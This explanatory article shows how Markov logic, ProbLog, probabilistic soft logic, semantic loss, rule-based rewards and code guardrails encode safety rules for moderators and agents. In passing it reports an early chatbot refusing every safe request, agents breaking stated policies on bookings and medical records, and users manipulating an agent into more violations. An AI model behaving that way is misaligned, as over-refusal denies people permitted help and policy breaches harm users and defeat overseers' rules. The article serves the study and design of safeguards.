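# Weighted Logical Rules as Safety Constraints in Neurosymbolic Systems

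## What weighted logical rules are and how three frameworks read them

A weighted logical rule is an if-then statement with a number attached. The statement can come directly from a safety policy, such as "if a message contains instructions for self-harm, it is unsafe" or "if there is an obstacle in front of the vehicle, the vehicle does not accelerate." The number controls how much the statement counts when it conflicts with other rules or with the data. Such rules come from statistical relational learning, which combines first-order logic with probability to model objects and their relations. They are now also used in neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. In these systems, a network turns a text or a camera image into uncertain judgements, the rules relate those judgements to one another, and a probabilistic reasoner computes an answer from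 the judgements and the rules.

Weighted logical rules are appealing as constraints on a learned system because a person can read a rule, argue with it and change it without retraining the network. It is much harder to determine whether the rules can hold the system to a specification, and doing so requires knowing what the number attached to each rule means. Markov logic networks (MLNs), ProbLog and probabilistic soft logic (PSL) accept rules written in almost the same form but use the number in quite different ways.

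### One policy sentence, taken apart

Take a moderation system that checks messages before a chatbot answers them. Its policy needs predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular things. Two are enough here: instructions(M), true when message M contains self-harm instructions, and unsafe(M), true when M is unsafe. M is a variable that stands for any message. The rule is then

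instructions(M) ⇒ unsafe(M)

Replacing the variable with a particular message, m1, gives a ground rule: instructions(m1) ⇒ unsafe(m1). A rule with one variable has one ground rule per message. A rule about pairs of messages, such as one saying that a message quoting an unsafe message is also unsafe, has one per pair, so a thousand messages produce a million ground rules.

A possible world is a complete assignment of true or false to every ground predicate. One message and two predicates give four worlds, and only the world where m1 contains instructions and is not unsafe breaks the rule. An implication holds whenever its condition is false, so a harmless recipe satisfies the rule, and so does a message that is unsafe for some unrelated reason. This changes the arithmetic further on.

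A hard rule must hold in every permitted world. A soft rule allows exceptions but penalizes them according to its weight. Every rule in ordinary first-order logic is hard, which is limiting because, as Richardson and Domingos (2006) point out in *Markov logic networks*, it is very difficult in most domains to think of a non-trivial rule that is always true. They asked four volunteers to write down rules about their own university department, merged the results into 96 formulas, and found that the collection was inconsistent. In pure logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the merged rules were useless until repaired, but with weights attached the same rules could still produce answers.

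### From logic programs to Markov logic, ProbLog and PSL

Attempts to combine logic and probability in one language go back to the early 1990s, when David Poole introduced probabilistic logic programs. In 1995 Taisuke Sato gave such programs a rigorous meaning, the distribution semantics, and he later produced the first algorithm for learning their probabilities. By the end of the decade this work had become its own field. In 1999 Nir Friedman, Lise Getoor, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer described how to learn probabilistic relational models, which extend Bayesian networks to databases of linked objects. The field's standard tasks, which did not include safety, were predicting links between people, classifying connected documents and spotting duplicate records.

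Many early languages allowed only a restricted part of logic to keep computation manageable. Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson began work on Markov logic in 2003 and dropped this restriction, letting any first-order formula carry a weight if the domain was finite. ProbLog followed in 2007 as an extension of the programming language Prolog. Its designers deliberately used an older semantics, which *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) presents as an instance of Sato's. PSL grew out of papers that began to appear in 2010, and Bach, Broecheler and colleagues gave the full account in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2017). They wanted to handle larger problems, but finding the best world under weighted true-or-false rules is NP-hard. They therefore let truth values vary continuously between 0 and 1, which turns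 the search into a convex optimisation problem.

The three frameworks fall into two families. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) groups ProbLog with directed models such as Bayesian networks, where rules derive conclusions from conditions. MLNs and PSL belong with undirected models, where a rule is a constraint relating several statements and has no built-in direction. Most of the disagreements in the worked example below come from this split.

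### Markov logic

An MLN is a set of weighted first-order formulas. It gives each possible world x the probability

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here i runs over the rules, w_i is the weight of rule i, and n_i(x) is the number of ground versions of rule i that hold in world x. The constant Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If two worlds are identical except that one breaks an additional ground rule of weight w, that world is less probable by a factor of e^w, which is about 7.4 for a weight of 2. As the weight grows without limit, the probability of any world that breaks the rule shrinks to zero, so a hard rule is a soft rule with infinite weight.

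Richardson and Domingos consider a single implication with weight w and no other information. Each of the three worlds that satisfy it has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1), and the one that violates it has probability 1/(3e^w + 1). Given that the condition is true, the conclusion has probability 1/(1 + e^−w), which is 0.88 for a weight of 2.

A moderation system also has a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives m1 a score of 0.6 for containing self-harm instructions and 0.48 for being unsafe. With a cut-off of 0.5, the message passes, even though it probably contains self-harm instructions, which the policy forbids. The scoring formula in *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), a guardrail for language models, is one way to combine the rule with these scores. For each world, the formula multiplies the scores together, using one minus the score for any false predicate, and then multiplies the product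 by e^w if the rule holds. With a weight of 2, the four worlds have the following values.

| instructions(m1) | unsafe(m1) | Product of scores | Rule holds | After the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.288 | yes | 2.128 | 0.394 |
| true | false | 0.312 | no | 0.312 | 0.058 |
| false | true | 0.192 | yes | 1.419 | 0.263 |
| false | false | 0.208 | yes | 1.537 | 0.285 |

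Adding the two rows in which m1 is unsafe gives P(unsafe) = 0.657. The rule has raised it from 0.48, and the message no longer passes.

The model is still an ordinary MLN, because multiplying by a score s when a predicate is true and by 1 − s when it is false has the same effect as adding a one-predicate rule with weight ln(s/(1 − s)). This weight is 0.41 for the instructions score and −0.08 for the unsafe score. Everything in the model is therefore measured in log odds, where the odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false.

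The weight of 2 adds exactly 2 to the log odds that the rule holds, raising that probability from 0.69 to 0.94, but the log odds that the message is unsafe rise by only 0.73. The rule also lowers the probability that m1 contains instructions from 0.60 to 0.45. An implication holds whenever its conclusion is true or its condition is false, so the MLN makes the conclusion more probable and the condition less probable. A policy writer who meant "treat these messages as unsafe" probably did not intend the second effect. If a second process sends every message with an instructions score above 0.5 to a crisis team, adding this rule would stop m1 from being sent.

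Making the rule hard doesn't help with that. With infinite weight, P(unsafe) reaches only 0.70 and P(instructions) drops to 0.42. The hard rule excludes every world in which m1 contains instructions but isn't unsafe, but it doesn't guarantee that the system flags m1, because the classifier assigned a probability below 1 to m1 containing instructions.

Richardson and Domingos describe a formula's weight as the log odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal", but they note that this condition usually doesn't hold. When two formulas share a predicate, it may be impossible to change the truth value of one without changing the other's, and a formula's weight then no longer corresponds one-to-one with its probability.

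### MAP and marginal inference

The figure of 0.66 comes from marginal inference, which computes the probability of a statement by adding up the probabilities of all the possible worlds where it is true. If some facts are already known, the sum includes only worlds that agree with those facts, and it is divided by the total probability of all worlds that agree with them. MAP inference instead finds the single most probable world, which is the first row of the table, where m1 contains instructions and is unsafe.

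That world is the most probable of the four, but its probability is only 0.39, so it is more likely than not to be wrong in some respect. MAP inference returns a complete and consistent set of decisions but does not indicate how close the second most probable world was.

The two methods can give opposite results for the same message. If the rule's weight is lowered to 0.1, the most probable world is still the one where m1 is unsafe, by 0.318 to 0.312 before normalisation, so a system that uses MAP inference blocks the message. But the marginal probability that m1 is unsafe is now 0.495, so a system that compares marginals with a cut-off of 0.5 lets it through. Marginals can also lead to decisions that break a hard rule, even though every permitted world obeys it. If a hard rule requires exactly one of three equally likely categories to apply, each has a marginal of one third and none passes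 the cut-off. The choice of inference method is therefore part of the specification of a safety constraint. Both methods require a lot of computation as predicates multiply, since every additional ground predicate doubles the number of worlds.

### Probabilistic soft logic

PSL replaces true and false with truth values from 0 to 1 and takes its definitions of "and", "or" and "not" from Łukasiewicz logic. The negation of x is 1 − x, "x or y" is the smaller of x + y and 1, and "x and y" is the larger of x + y − 1 and 0. When x and y are each 0 or 1, these definitions agree with ordinary logic.

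An implication is the same as "not the condition, or the conclusion", so the moderation rule has the truth value min(1 − instructions + unsafe, 1). With scores of 0.6 for instructions and 0.48 for unsafe, the truth value is 0.88. The rule is 0.12 short of fully satisfied, a gap known in PSL as the distance to satisfaction. For a simple implication, this is the amount by which the condition exceeds the conclusion. Each ground rule contributes a penalty equal to its weight times its distance, so at weight 2 the penalty is 0.24.

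In general, PSL assigns a probability density to a list y of truth values:

$$P(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j\,\big(\max\{\ell_j(y),0\}\big)^{p_j}\Big)$$

The index j runs over the ground rules, and w_j is a nonnegative weight. The function ℓ_j is linear in the truth values. When it is positive, it equals the distance to satisfaction; otherwise the rule holds and the penalty is zero. The penalty is called a hinge loss because its graph is flat and then rises at an angle. The designer sets the exponent p_j to 1 or 2. Z is now an integral over all permitted truth values instead of a sum over worlds. Hard rules are separate linear constraints, and any y that violates one has density zero.

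If both scores are fixed observations, the penalty of 0.24 only measures how badly they fit the rule. For the rule to have an effect, the truth value of unsafe(m1) must be variable, and something must keep it near the classifier's score. Suppose the designer fixes instructions at 0.6 and adds a preference, with weight 1, for keeping unsafe close to 0.48. MAP inference then finds the value of unsafe with the lowest total penalty. With exponent 1, that value is exactly 0.6, the lowest that satisfies the rule. Raising the rule's weight from 2 to 20 changes nothing, because the rule's penalty is already zero. Lowering the weight below 1 returns unsafe to 0.48. Bach and colleagues call this behaviour "winner take all" and offer the squared penalty as a remedy. With exponent 2 and the original weights of 2 and 1, unsafe is 0.56, between the classifier's score and the value that satisfies the rule.

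In general, it is a mistake to read that 0.56 as a probability. Under the Łukasiewicz definition, "m1 contains instructions and is unsafe" has a truth value of 0.08 when the parts are 0.6 and 0.48. If they were probabilities of independent events, the answer would be 0.288. Bach and colleagues allow several readings of the values, including degrees of belief, confidences and rankings, depending on the application. The continuous scale is natural for a quantity that comes in degrees, such as how similar two texts are. But if a message either crosses a policy line or doesn't, somebody still has to pick a cut-off, and the rule's weight is no help in choosing it.

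### ProbLog

A ProbLog program has two parts. Independent facts carry probabilities, and rules derive further statements from them. The compact formula in *DeepProbLog* (2018) by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues for the probability of a statement q is

$$P(q)=\sum_{F\subseteq\mathcal{F}:\;q\in w_F}\;\prod_{f\in F}p_f\prod_{f\in\mathcal{F}\setminus F}(1-p_f)$$

The set 𝓕 contains all the probabilistic facts, and p_f is the probability of fact f. F is one possible selection of facts that turn out to be true. The world w_F contains those facts and everything the rules derive from them. The formula adds the probabilities of all selections whose world contains q. With n facts, there are 2^n selections.

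ProbLog also interprets rules differently from an MLN, treating as false whatever the rules and the selected facts fail to derive. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* with the rule "a if b". Read as a first-order logic formula, the rule allows three worlds, but a logic program containing only this rule allows just one, where a and b are both false because nothing makes either of them true. ProbLog rules therefore work as definitions. If the moderation rule is the only rule about unsafe messages, a message can be unsafe only if it contains self-harm instructions.

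Now attach a probability of 0.9 to the rule:

`0.9::unsafe(m1) :- instructions(m1).`

The symbol `:-` means "if". According to ProbLog's documentation, this kind of line makes the conclusion true with 90% probability when the condition is true, and it is shorthand for a fact and a rule. The fact, which could be named `rule_applies`, is true with probability 0.9. The rule makes `m1` unsafe if it contains instructions and `rule_applies` is true. The rule itself is therefore hard, and all the uncertainty comes from whether `rule_applies` is true.

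With a probability of 0.6 for instructions, P(unsafe) is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This calculation does not use the classifier's own score of 0.48 for unsafe, but a designer can add that score as a second, separate cause. When several rules share a conclusion, ProbLog combines them with the "noisy-or" formula, which multiplies the probabilities that each cause fails and subtracts the product from one. ProbLog's *Tossing coins* tutorial demonstrates this with two coins. With both causes, P(unsafe) is 1 − (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.48), or about 0.76.

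Both numbers are questionable. The 0.54 leaves out one of the classifier's two scores. The 0.76 depends on the two scores being independent evidence, but both came from the same message, and the unsafe score very likely already reflects the instructions. ProbLog computes both answers correctly from the assumptions in the program, but in this case the answer depends mostly on which assumptions those are.

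In the second program, 0.9 is the probability that the instructions, acting alone, make the message unsafe. The probability that a message is unsafe given that it contains instructions is higher, at 0.948, because the other cause may also operate. *CP-logic* (Vennekens, 2009) develops this causal reading in detail through a language of probabilistic causal laws, and proves that its theories have the same kind of formal meaning as probabilistic logic programs. The causal reading also fits the direction of influence. Adding the rule leaves the probability of instructions at 0.60, whereas in the MLN it fell to 0.45. The probability changes only when something is observed. If a human reviewer establishes that m1 is safe, the probability that it contains instructions falls to 0.13.

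ProbLog's *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities* explains that a probability on a rule with variables applies independently to each ground version, meaning each copy of the rule with specific values filled in. If a hundred messages contain instructions and nothing else can make them unsafe, the 0.9 rule leaves about ten of them not unsafe. This suits a rule with scattered exceptions, but not a designer who is 90% confident that the rule belongs in the policy at all, because then the rule should apply to all hundred messages or to none. The notation had that all-or-nothing meaning in early ProbLog publications, but in the current language the designer has to write a single probabilistic fact shared by every ground version. The independence also extends to variables that appear only in a rule's condition. If a rule with probability 0.7 makes a message unsafe when some user has reported it,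 the message is unsafe with probability 0.7 after a report from one user and 0.973 after reports from three.

Fierens and colleagues show that any ground ProbLog program has an equivalent ground MLN, with the rules as hard formulas and the logarithms of the probabilities as weights. The equivalence holds only at the ground level. ProbLog can define chains of any length, for instance that a message descends from a banned document if it quotes the document or something that descends from it. Neither first-order logic nor Markov logic can in general express that definition.

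### Neural predicates

The scores in the example came from a classifier. A predicate whose probability is the output of a neural network is called a neural predicate. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced the idea to ProbLog in DeepProbLog, observing that ProbLog needs a probability for each fact but that the probability can come from any source. When the reasoner encounters a neural predicate, it runs the network on the relevant input and uses the output as the fact's probability. The outputs must add up to one for a choice among several labels, but a yes-or-no property such as instructions(m1) needs only a single number, a case that *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) calls a neural fact. *NeuPSL* (2022) extends PSL in the same way. None of this ensures that the network's output means what the predicate's name suggests. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges,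 Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that keeping an output between 0 and 1 only gives it a valid range, and that a system can provably satisfy its formal specification while failing to do what the user wanted.

### What the number measures

The same policy sentence gives P(unsafe) = 0.66 in an MLN, 0.54 or 0.76 in ProbLog, and a truth value of 0.60 or 0.56 in PSL. Part of the spread comes from the number attached to the rule, which is 2 in the MLN and PSL but 0.9 in ProbLog. Converting between these numbers doesn't make the results agree. An MLN weight of 2.2 makes the conclusion 90% likely when the rule stands alone and its condition is true, but with the classifier's scores included, it still gives 0.66, which matches neither ProbLog figure. PSL, with exponent 1, gives 0.60 for any rule weight above 1. The numbers don't convert because each measures something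 different. In Markov logic, the number is a contribution to log odds; in ProbLog, it is the probability that a cause produces its effect; and in PSL, it is the penalty per unit of shortfall.

None of the three frameworks uses a weight to measure how much a rule matters morally. PSL comes closest. Bach and colleagues describe a weight as showing how important it is to satisfy one constraint relative to others, but that importance applies only within the model. Doubling every weight in a PSL program does not change the MAP answer. The number of ground rules matters as much as their weights. Ten violations at weight 1 add the same penalty as one equal-sized violation at weight 10, so a minor rule that applies to every pair of messages can outweigh a serious one that applies to a single message.

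The confusion is more dangerous in Markov logic and ProbLog. For example, one rule might classify a message containing a slur as abusive, and another might classify a message asking how to culture a certain pathogen as coming from somebody planning an attack. The slur rule holds most of the time, and its violations do limited harm. The pathogen rule is nearly always false, because nearly everybody who asks is a student or works in a laboratory, but the rare true case is far worse. A designer who gives the pathogen rule a huge weight because an attack would be terrible is in effect encoding the claim that most people who ask about pathogens are attackers, which makes every probability computed from that rule wrong.

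Stakes can also be represented outside the rule weights. DTProbLog, the decision-making extension of ProbLog, attaches utilities to outcomes and keeps them separate from the probabilities. Even a simple cut-off can account for stakes. If letting an unsafe message through is twice as bad as blocking a safe one, the system should block any message whose probability of being unsafe is above one third. With a probability of 0.48, m1 would have been blocked without any rule.

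## Deciding where the rules act and how binding they are

A cut-off of one third acts on m1 after the classifier has produced its scores. The designer could instead apply the moderation rule during training, by penalising the classifier whenever its scores break it. Or the designer could build the rule into the network's last layer, so that the network never labels a message as containing instructions but not unsafe. Where to apply the rule matters at least as much as the choice between MLNs, ProbLog and PSL, because it determines whether anything prevents violations once the system is in use.

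Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Training penalties and rewards encourage compliance, but the network may still violate a rule when doing so improves its performance on something else, and good behaviour on past inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on the next one. Enforcement requires an explicit component that runs whenever the system runs and checks, restricts, repairs or rejects the network's proposed outputs.

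Whether a rule is hard or soft is separate from where it acts. A hard rule that appears only in a training loss encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it. Soft rules can run on every message, as they do in R²-Guard, without ruling out any violation.

### Penalties during training

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a number called the loss, which normally measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added to the loss a term that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying a logical constraint.

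Suppose a constraint α relates several yes-or-no labels, and the network gives label i the probability p_i. If the labels are independent, each world's probability is the product of its scores, as in the table for m1. Adding these products over all the worlds that satisfy α gives the probability that the output complies. Semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L(\alpha,p)=-\ln\sum_{x\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

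The sum runs over the worlds x that satisfy α, and x_i is 1 if label i is true in x and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when compliance is certain and grows without limit as the probability of compliance approaches zero. If the constraint is a single label, the formula reduces to −ln p, the standard loss for a labelled training example.

Suppose the moderation system must assign each message exactly one of three actions: allow, block or escalate to a human. The network scores the actions separately and gives one message 0.7 for allow, 0.6 for block and 0.1 for escalate. Three worlds satisfy the constraint, one for each action.

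| World | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.252 |
| Block only | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Escalate only | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Total | | 0.426 |

The semantic loss is −ln 0.426, or 0.85. The most probable world, with probability 0.378, breaks the constraint because the system both allows and blocks the message. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to each score gives the same result. Training on this loss pushes down the score for block about twice as hard as the score for allow. If the scores reach 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, the probability of compliance is 0.78 and the loss falls to 0.24.

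The loss would be just as low if the 0.9 were on block. Semantic loss rewards a network for confidently choosing any permitted output, whether or not it is right. This is useful when most of the data has no labels. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, adding the exactly-one constraint on the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But a network can satisfy a safety constraint every time and still make the wrong decision.

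In training, the full loss is the ordinary loss plus w times the semantic loss. The coefficient w sets how much satisfying the constraint counts relative to matching the labels, and is not a weight in the Markov logic sense. At any finite w, the network that minimizes the full loss may still violate the constraint on some inputs if doing so lets it match the labels better. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some of the connections missing. On new grids, 7% of its outputs were valid paths between the two points when it was trained without semantic loss. With semantic loss, 70% were valid and 30% were still invalid.

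Almost all the extra computation happens during training. The sum over worlds becomes unmanageable for complicated constraints, so Xu and colleagues first compile the constraint into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some constraints the compilation is hard. The trained network runs as fast as one trained without the constraint, but it contains no rule that anyone can inspect, which Marra and colleagues count as a disadvantage of including symbolic knowledge in a training objective.

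### Fuzzy losses and the wording of a rule

Logic Tensor Networks (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) need no compilation. Neural networks supply the truth values, which lie between 0 and 1 as in PSL, and each logical connective becomes simple arithmetic. In the version Badreddine and colleagues recommend, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is a + b − ab, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab. The training loss is one minus the overall satisfaction of the rules.

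For the moderation rule with scores of 0.6 and 0.48, the truth value is 1 − 0.6 + 0.288 = 0.688. This is also the probability that the rule holds if the scores are independent, so for a simple implication the fuzzy calculation and semantic loss start from the same number. They differ once a label appears more than once. The exactly-one constraint can be written as "at least one action, and no two together" or as "allow alone, or block alone, or escalate alone", which are equivalent in ordinary logic. With scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the first wording has a truth value of 0.452 and the second 0.381, while the actual probability is 0.426.

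Two people can therefore word the same policy differently and train different networks. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it depends only on which worlds satisfy the constraint. Xu and colleagues found a worse case of the problem when they tried a fuzzy encoding of the exactly-one constraint for comparison. One wording gave a value of 1 whatever the network did, so the network could learn nothing from it, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1.

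Rules about many objects raise a further question of strictness. For a rule that covers n cases with truth values a_1 to a_n, Badreddine and colleagues use

$$1-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where the designer picks p. Take a hundred messages, ninety-nine of which satisfy the rule perfectly while one breaks it completely. With p = 1 the rule counts as 0.99 satisfied, with p = 2 as 0.90 and with p = 10 as 0.37. A designer who cares about the one bad case needs a high p, and p is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in the text of the rule.

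Some of those ninety-nine may satisfy the rule only because they contain no instructions. Badreddine and colleagues provide guarded quantifiers, which apply a rule only to cases that meet a stated condition. If the bad message is the only one with instructions, a guarded rule has a satisfaction of 0 instead of 0.99. The condition must be either true or false, so it can't be a raw classifier score.

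Logic Tensor Networks remain in use. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the same formula for universal rules, with loan applications as its example. The networks need little computation and accept first-order rules directly, so they are attractive for guiding training, but they offer no more assurance at run time than semantic loss does.

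### Layers that rule out forbidden outputs

To get from encouragement to enforcement without leaving the network, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced the network's final layer. Their layer gives a combination of labels y, for input x, the probability

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

Here q is the network's distribution over combinations of labels, c is 1 if the combination satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(x) normalises the result, as Z does in Markov logic. In the three-action example, q gives the permitted combinations probabilities of 0.252, 0.162 and 0.012. Dividing by their total of 0.426 gives allow 0.59, block 0.38 and escalate 0.03. The combination in which the system both allows and blocks the message, which was the most probable under q, now has probability 0.

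Replacing the 1 and 0 in c with e^w and 1 gives the scoring formula that raised m1 from 0.48 to 0.66. A semantic probabilistic layer is therefore the hard-rule version of the same calculation. The q in the example treats the labels as independent, but Ahmed and colleagues also let q represent correlations between labels, which the network learns from data.

They compared the layer with semantic loss on three prediction tasks: the grid paths, a person's ranking of four kinds of sushi given their ranking of six others, and routes across 12-by-12 maps from the video game Warcraft II.

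| Task | Measure | Network alone | With semantic loss | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Grid paths | Exactly right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | Valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | Exactly right | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft routes | Valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| Warcraft routes | Exactly right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

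The validity figures for semantic loss are higher than the 69.9% and 55.3% in the original experiments. Even so, a network can label separate items accurately and still frequently violate a rule that connects them. In the Warcraft test, the network with semantic loss labelled 97.7% of the individual squares correctly, slightly more than the 96.3% for the layer, but almost four in ten of its routes were broken.

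The 100% figure follows from the formula and needs no experiment. It depends on the constraint being the right one, and it covers only the relation between labels. A layer that requires exactly one action can still allow a dangerous message. The layer must also run for every prediction, in time proportional to the product of the sizes of two circuits, one for q and one for c. Ahmed and colleagues report a size of 10¹⁰ for the compiled Warcraft constraint, for a map of only 144 squares.

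### Rules as rewards for chatbots

A layer of this kind needs a fixed list of labels, but a chatbot's reply is free text, and Ahmed and colleagues left language models to future work. Developers usually train a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning. A reward model, which is a network trained on people's rankings of replies, scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's 2024 method put rules into that score.

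Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A second language model grades each proposition by answering yes or no, and the probability of a "yes" becomes a feature φ_i. Rules then rank the combinations. If the chatbot ought to refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a reply with forbidden content. For a prompt p and a completion c, which is the chatbot's reply, the total reward is

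$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from the ordinary reward model. The weighted sum looks like the exponent in Markov logic, but the weights have a different job. Mu and colleagues fit them so that, for each pair of replies to the same prompt, the better one beats the worse one by a margin of at least 1 in total reward. Say the ordinary reward model gives a harmful but helpful reply 2.0 and a good refusal 1.5. The rules must then favour the refusal by 1.5. A weight here measures what it takes to overrule one particular reward model, and a different reward model needs different weights. Refitting is easy, since there are only around twenty features per type of response and a laptop finishes in a couple of minutes.

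The researchers compared the resulting model with two others, judging the replies themselves without knowing which model had written them. One was trained only on helpfulness data, and the other was also trained on safety ratings from human annotators.

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
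| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score that treats a harmful reply and a needless refusal as equally bad. Rule-based rewards score highest, at 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human ratings and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. A designer who thinks a harmful reply is ten times worse would judge these results differently, because nearly 3% of the replies from the rule-trained model still contained forbidden content. The rules are also applied through a grader, whose accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest.

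The rules did give the team control over the model's behaviour. An early version of the model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the test set because it had seen too few examples in which refusing was wrong, and the team had to add such examples by hand. A rule can instead penalise the refusal of a safe request directly whenever one comes up in training.

OpenAI stated in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Lilian Weng, one of the paper's authors, explained in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* why the rules are narrow. She said that asking people which reply is safer doesn't work as an instruction because "safe" is subjective, and that narrowing it down eventually produces the same rules that the model gets.

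The approach has since spread well beyond safety under the name of rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading a reply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that rewarding a model for a correct answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026) cites several uses of rubrics in post-training and alignment where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (June 2026), a survey, finds that rubrics help even where a program can, for instance by penalising bad reasoning steps that happen to lead to a correct result. This is published research and may not match how any company trains its current models, but it suggests that weighted criteria have been adopted mainly as training signals, which encourage a model to meet them.

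### Checks outside the model

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue for enforcing rules with ordinary program code in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They study agents (language models that act by calling software tools), particularly those with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings. Before the booking system cancels a ticket, a few lines of code can compare the user's identity with the name on the ticket and reject the call if they differ. The outcome doesn't depend on how the model was trained or whether a malicious customer has manipulated it. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails.

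In a review of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key word. Only seven had requirements precise enough to verify.

From the seven benchmarks they chose two with general policies, one for an airline's customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. They added a third, for an assistant that handles medical records, and had language models write its safety policy because it had none. They went through the policies sentence by sentence and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. That includes 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. Without the machine-written policy the share would be 86%, but for only two policies. Nearly all of the 93 require only checking a tool call's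 arguments, restricting its format, asking the user to confirm or sending a fixed reply. Five require tracking the order of actions or the flow of information.

They then ran the agents with and without the checks. In the table, "violations" is the share of tasks in which an agent without checks broke at least one enforceable requirement, even though its instructions contained the full policy.

| Agent | Violations without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
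|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place there were no violations. This result is guaranteed because the same code both counts violations and blocks them, and it doesn't cover requirements that the code can't enforce. More surprisingly, the checks didn't make the agents less useful. The gains in usefulness are statistically significant for the car and the medical records but not for the airline, which had only 50 tasks. From reading the logs, Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to the error message that a blocked call returns, after which the agent often finds a permitted way to finish the task.

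Both models are now old, and the drop from 52% to 20% suggests that newer ones would break fewer rules unaided. Hong and colleagues answer that a company facing one irreversible transaction needs a guarantee that the transaction can't happen, which a low average violation rate doesn't provide. Users can also manipulate a model into breaking rules. When simulated users of the medical agent tried to do this, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 23% to 62%.

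### When the facts are uncertain

A deterministic check is reliable only if the facts it reads are accurate. A program can look up whether a flight has departed, but to decide whether m1 contains self-harm instructions, it has only a score of 0.6. A rule that blocks every message with a score above 0.5 can be enforced perfectly, but it guarantees only that those messages are blocked, not that every message containing self-harm instructions is. Marra and colleagues therefore make a shield's guarantees conditional on its assumptions about perception and the environment, and say that uncertainty may call for probabilistic guarantees instead. Probabilistic logic shields take this approach, reweighting an agent's actions by how likely each is to be safe.

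The objection is strongest when several doubtful facts bear on one decision. Suppose a message scores 0.4 for containing instructions and 0.4 for containing a threat, and either would make it unsafe. Checking each score against a cut-off of 0.5 lets the message through. But if the two facts are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Lowering both cut-offs would catch this message, but also every message with a single middling score. A probabilistic reasoner can distinguish the two cases, but it has to assume how the facts are related. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

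Even the airline check can fail, because in Hong and colleagues' experiment the agent supplies the user identifier that the code compares with the ticket's owner. The check prevents the agent from cancelling somebody else's ticket only if that identifier is correct, so a real system would have to take it from the login rather than from the model.

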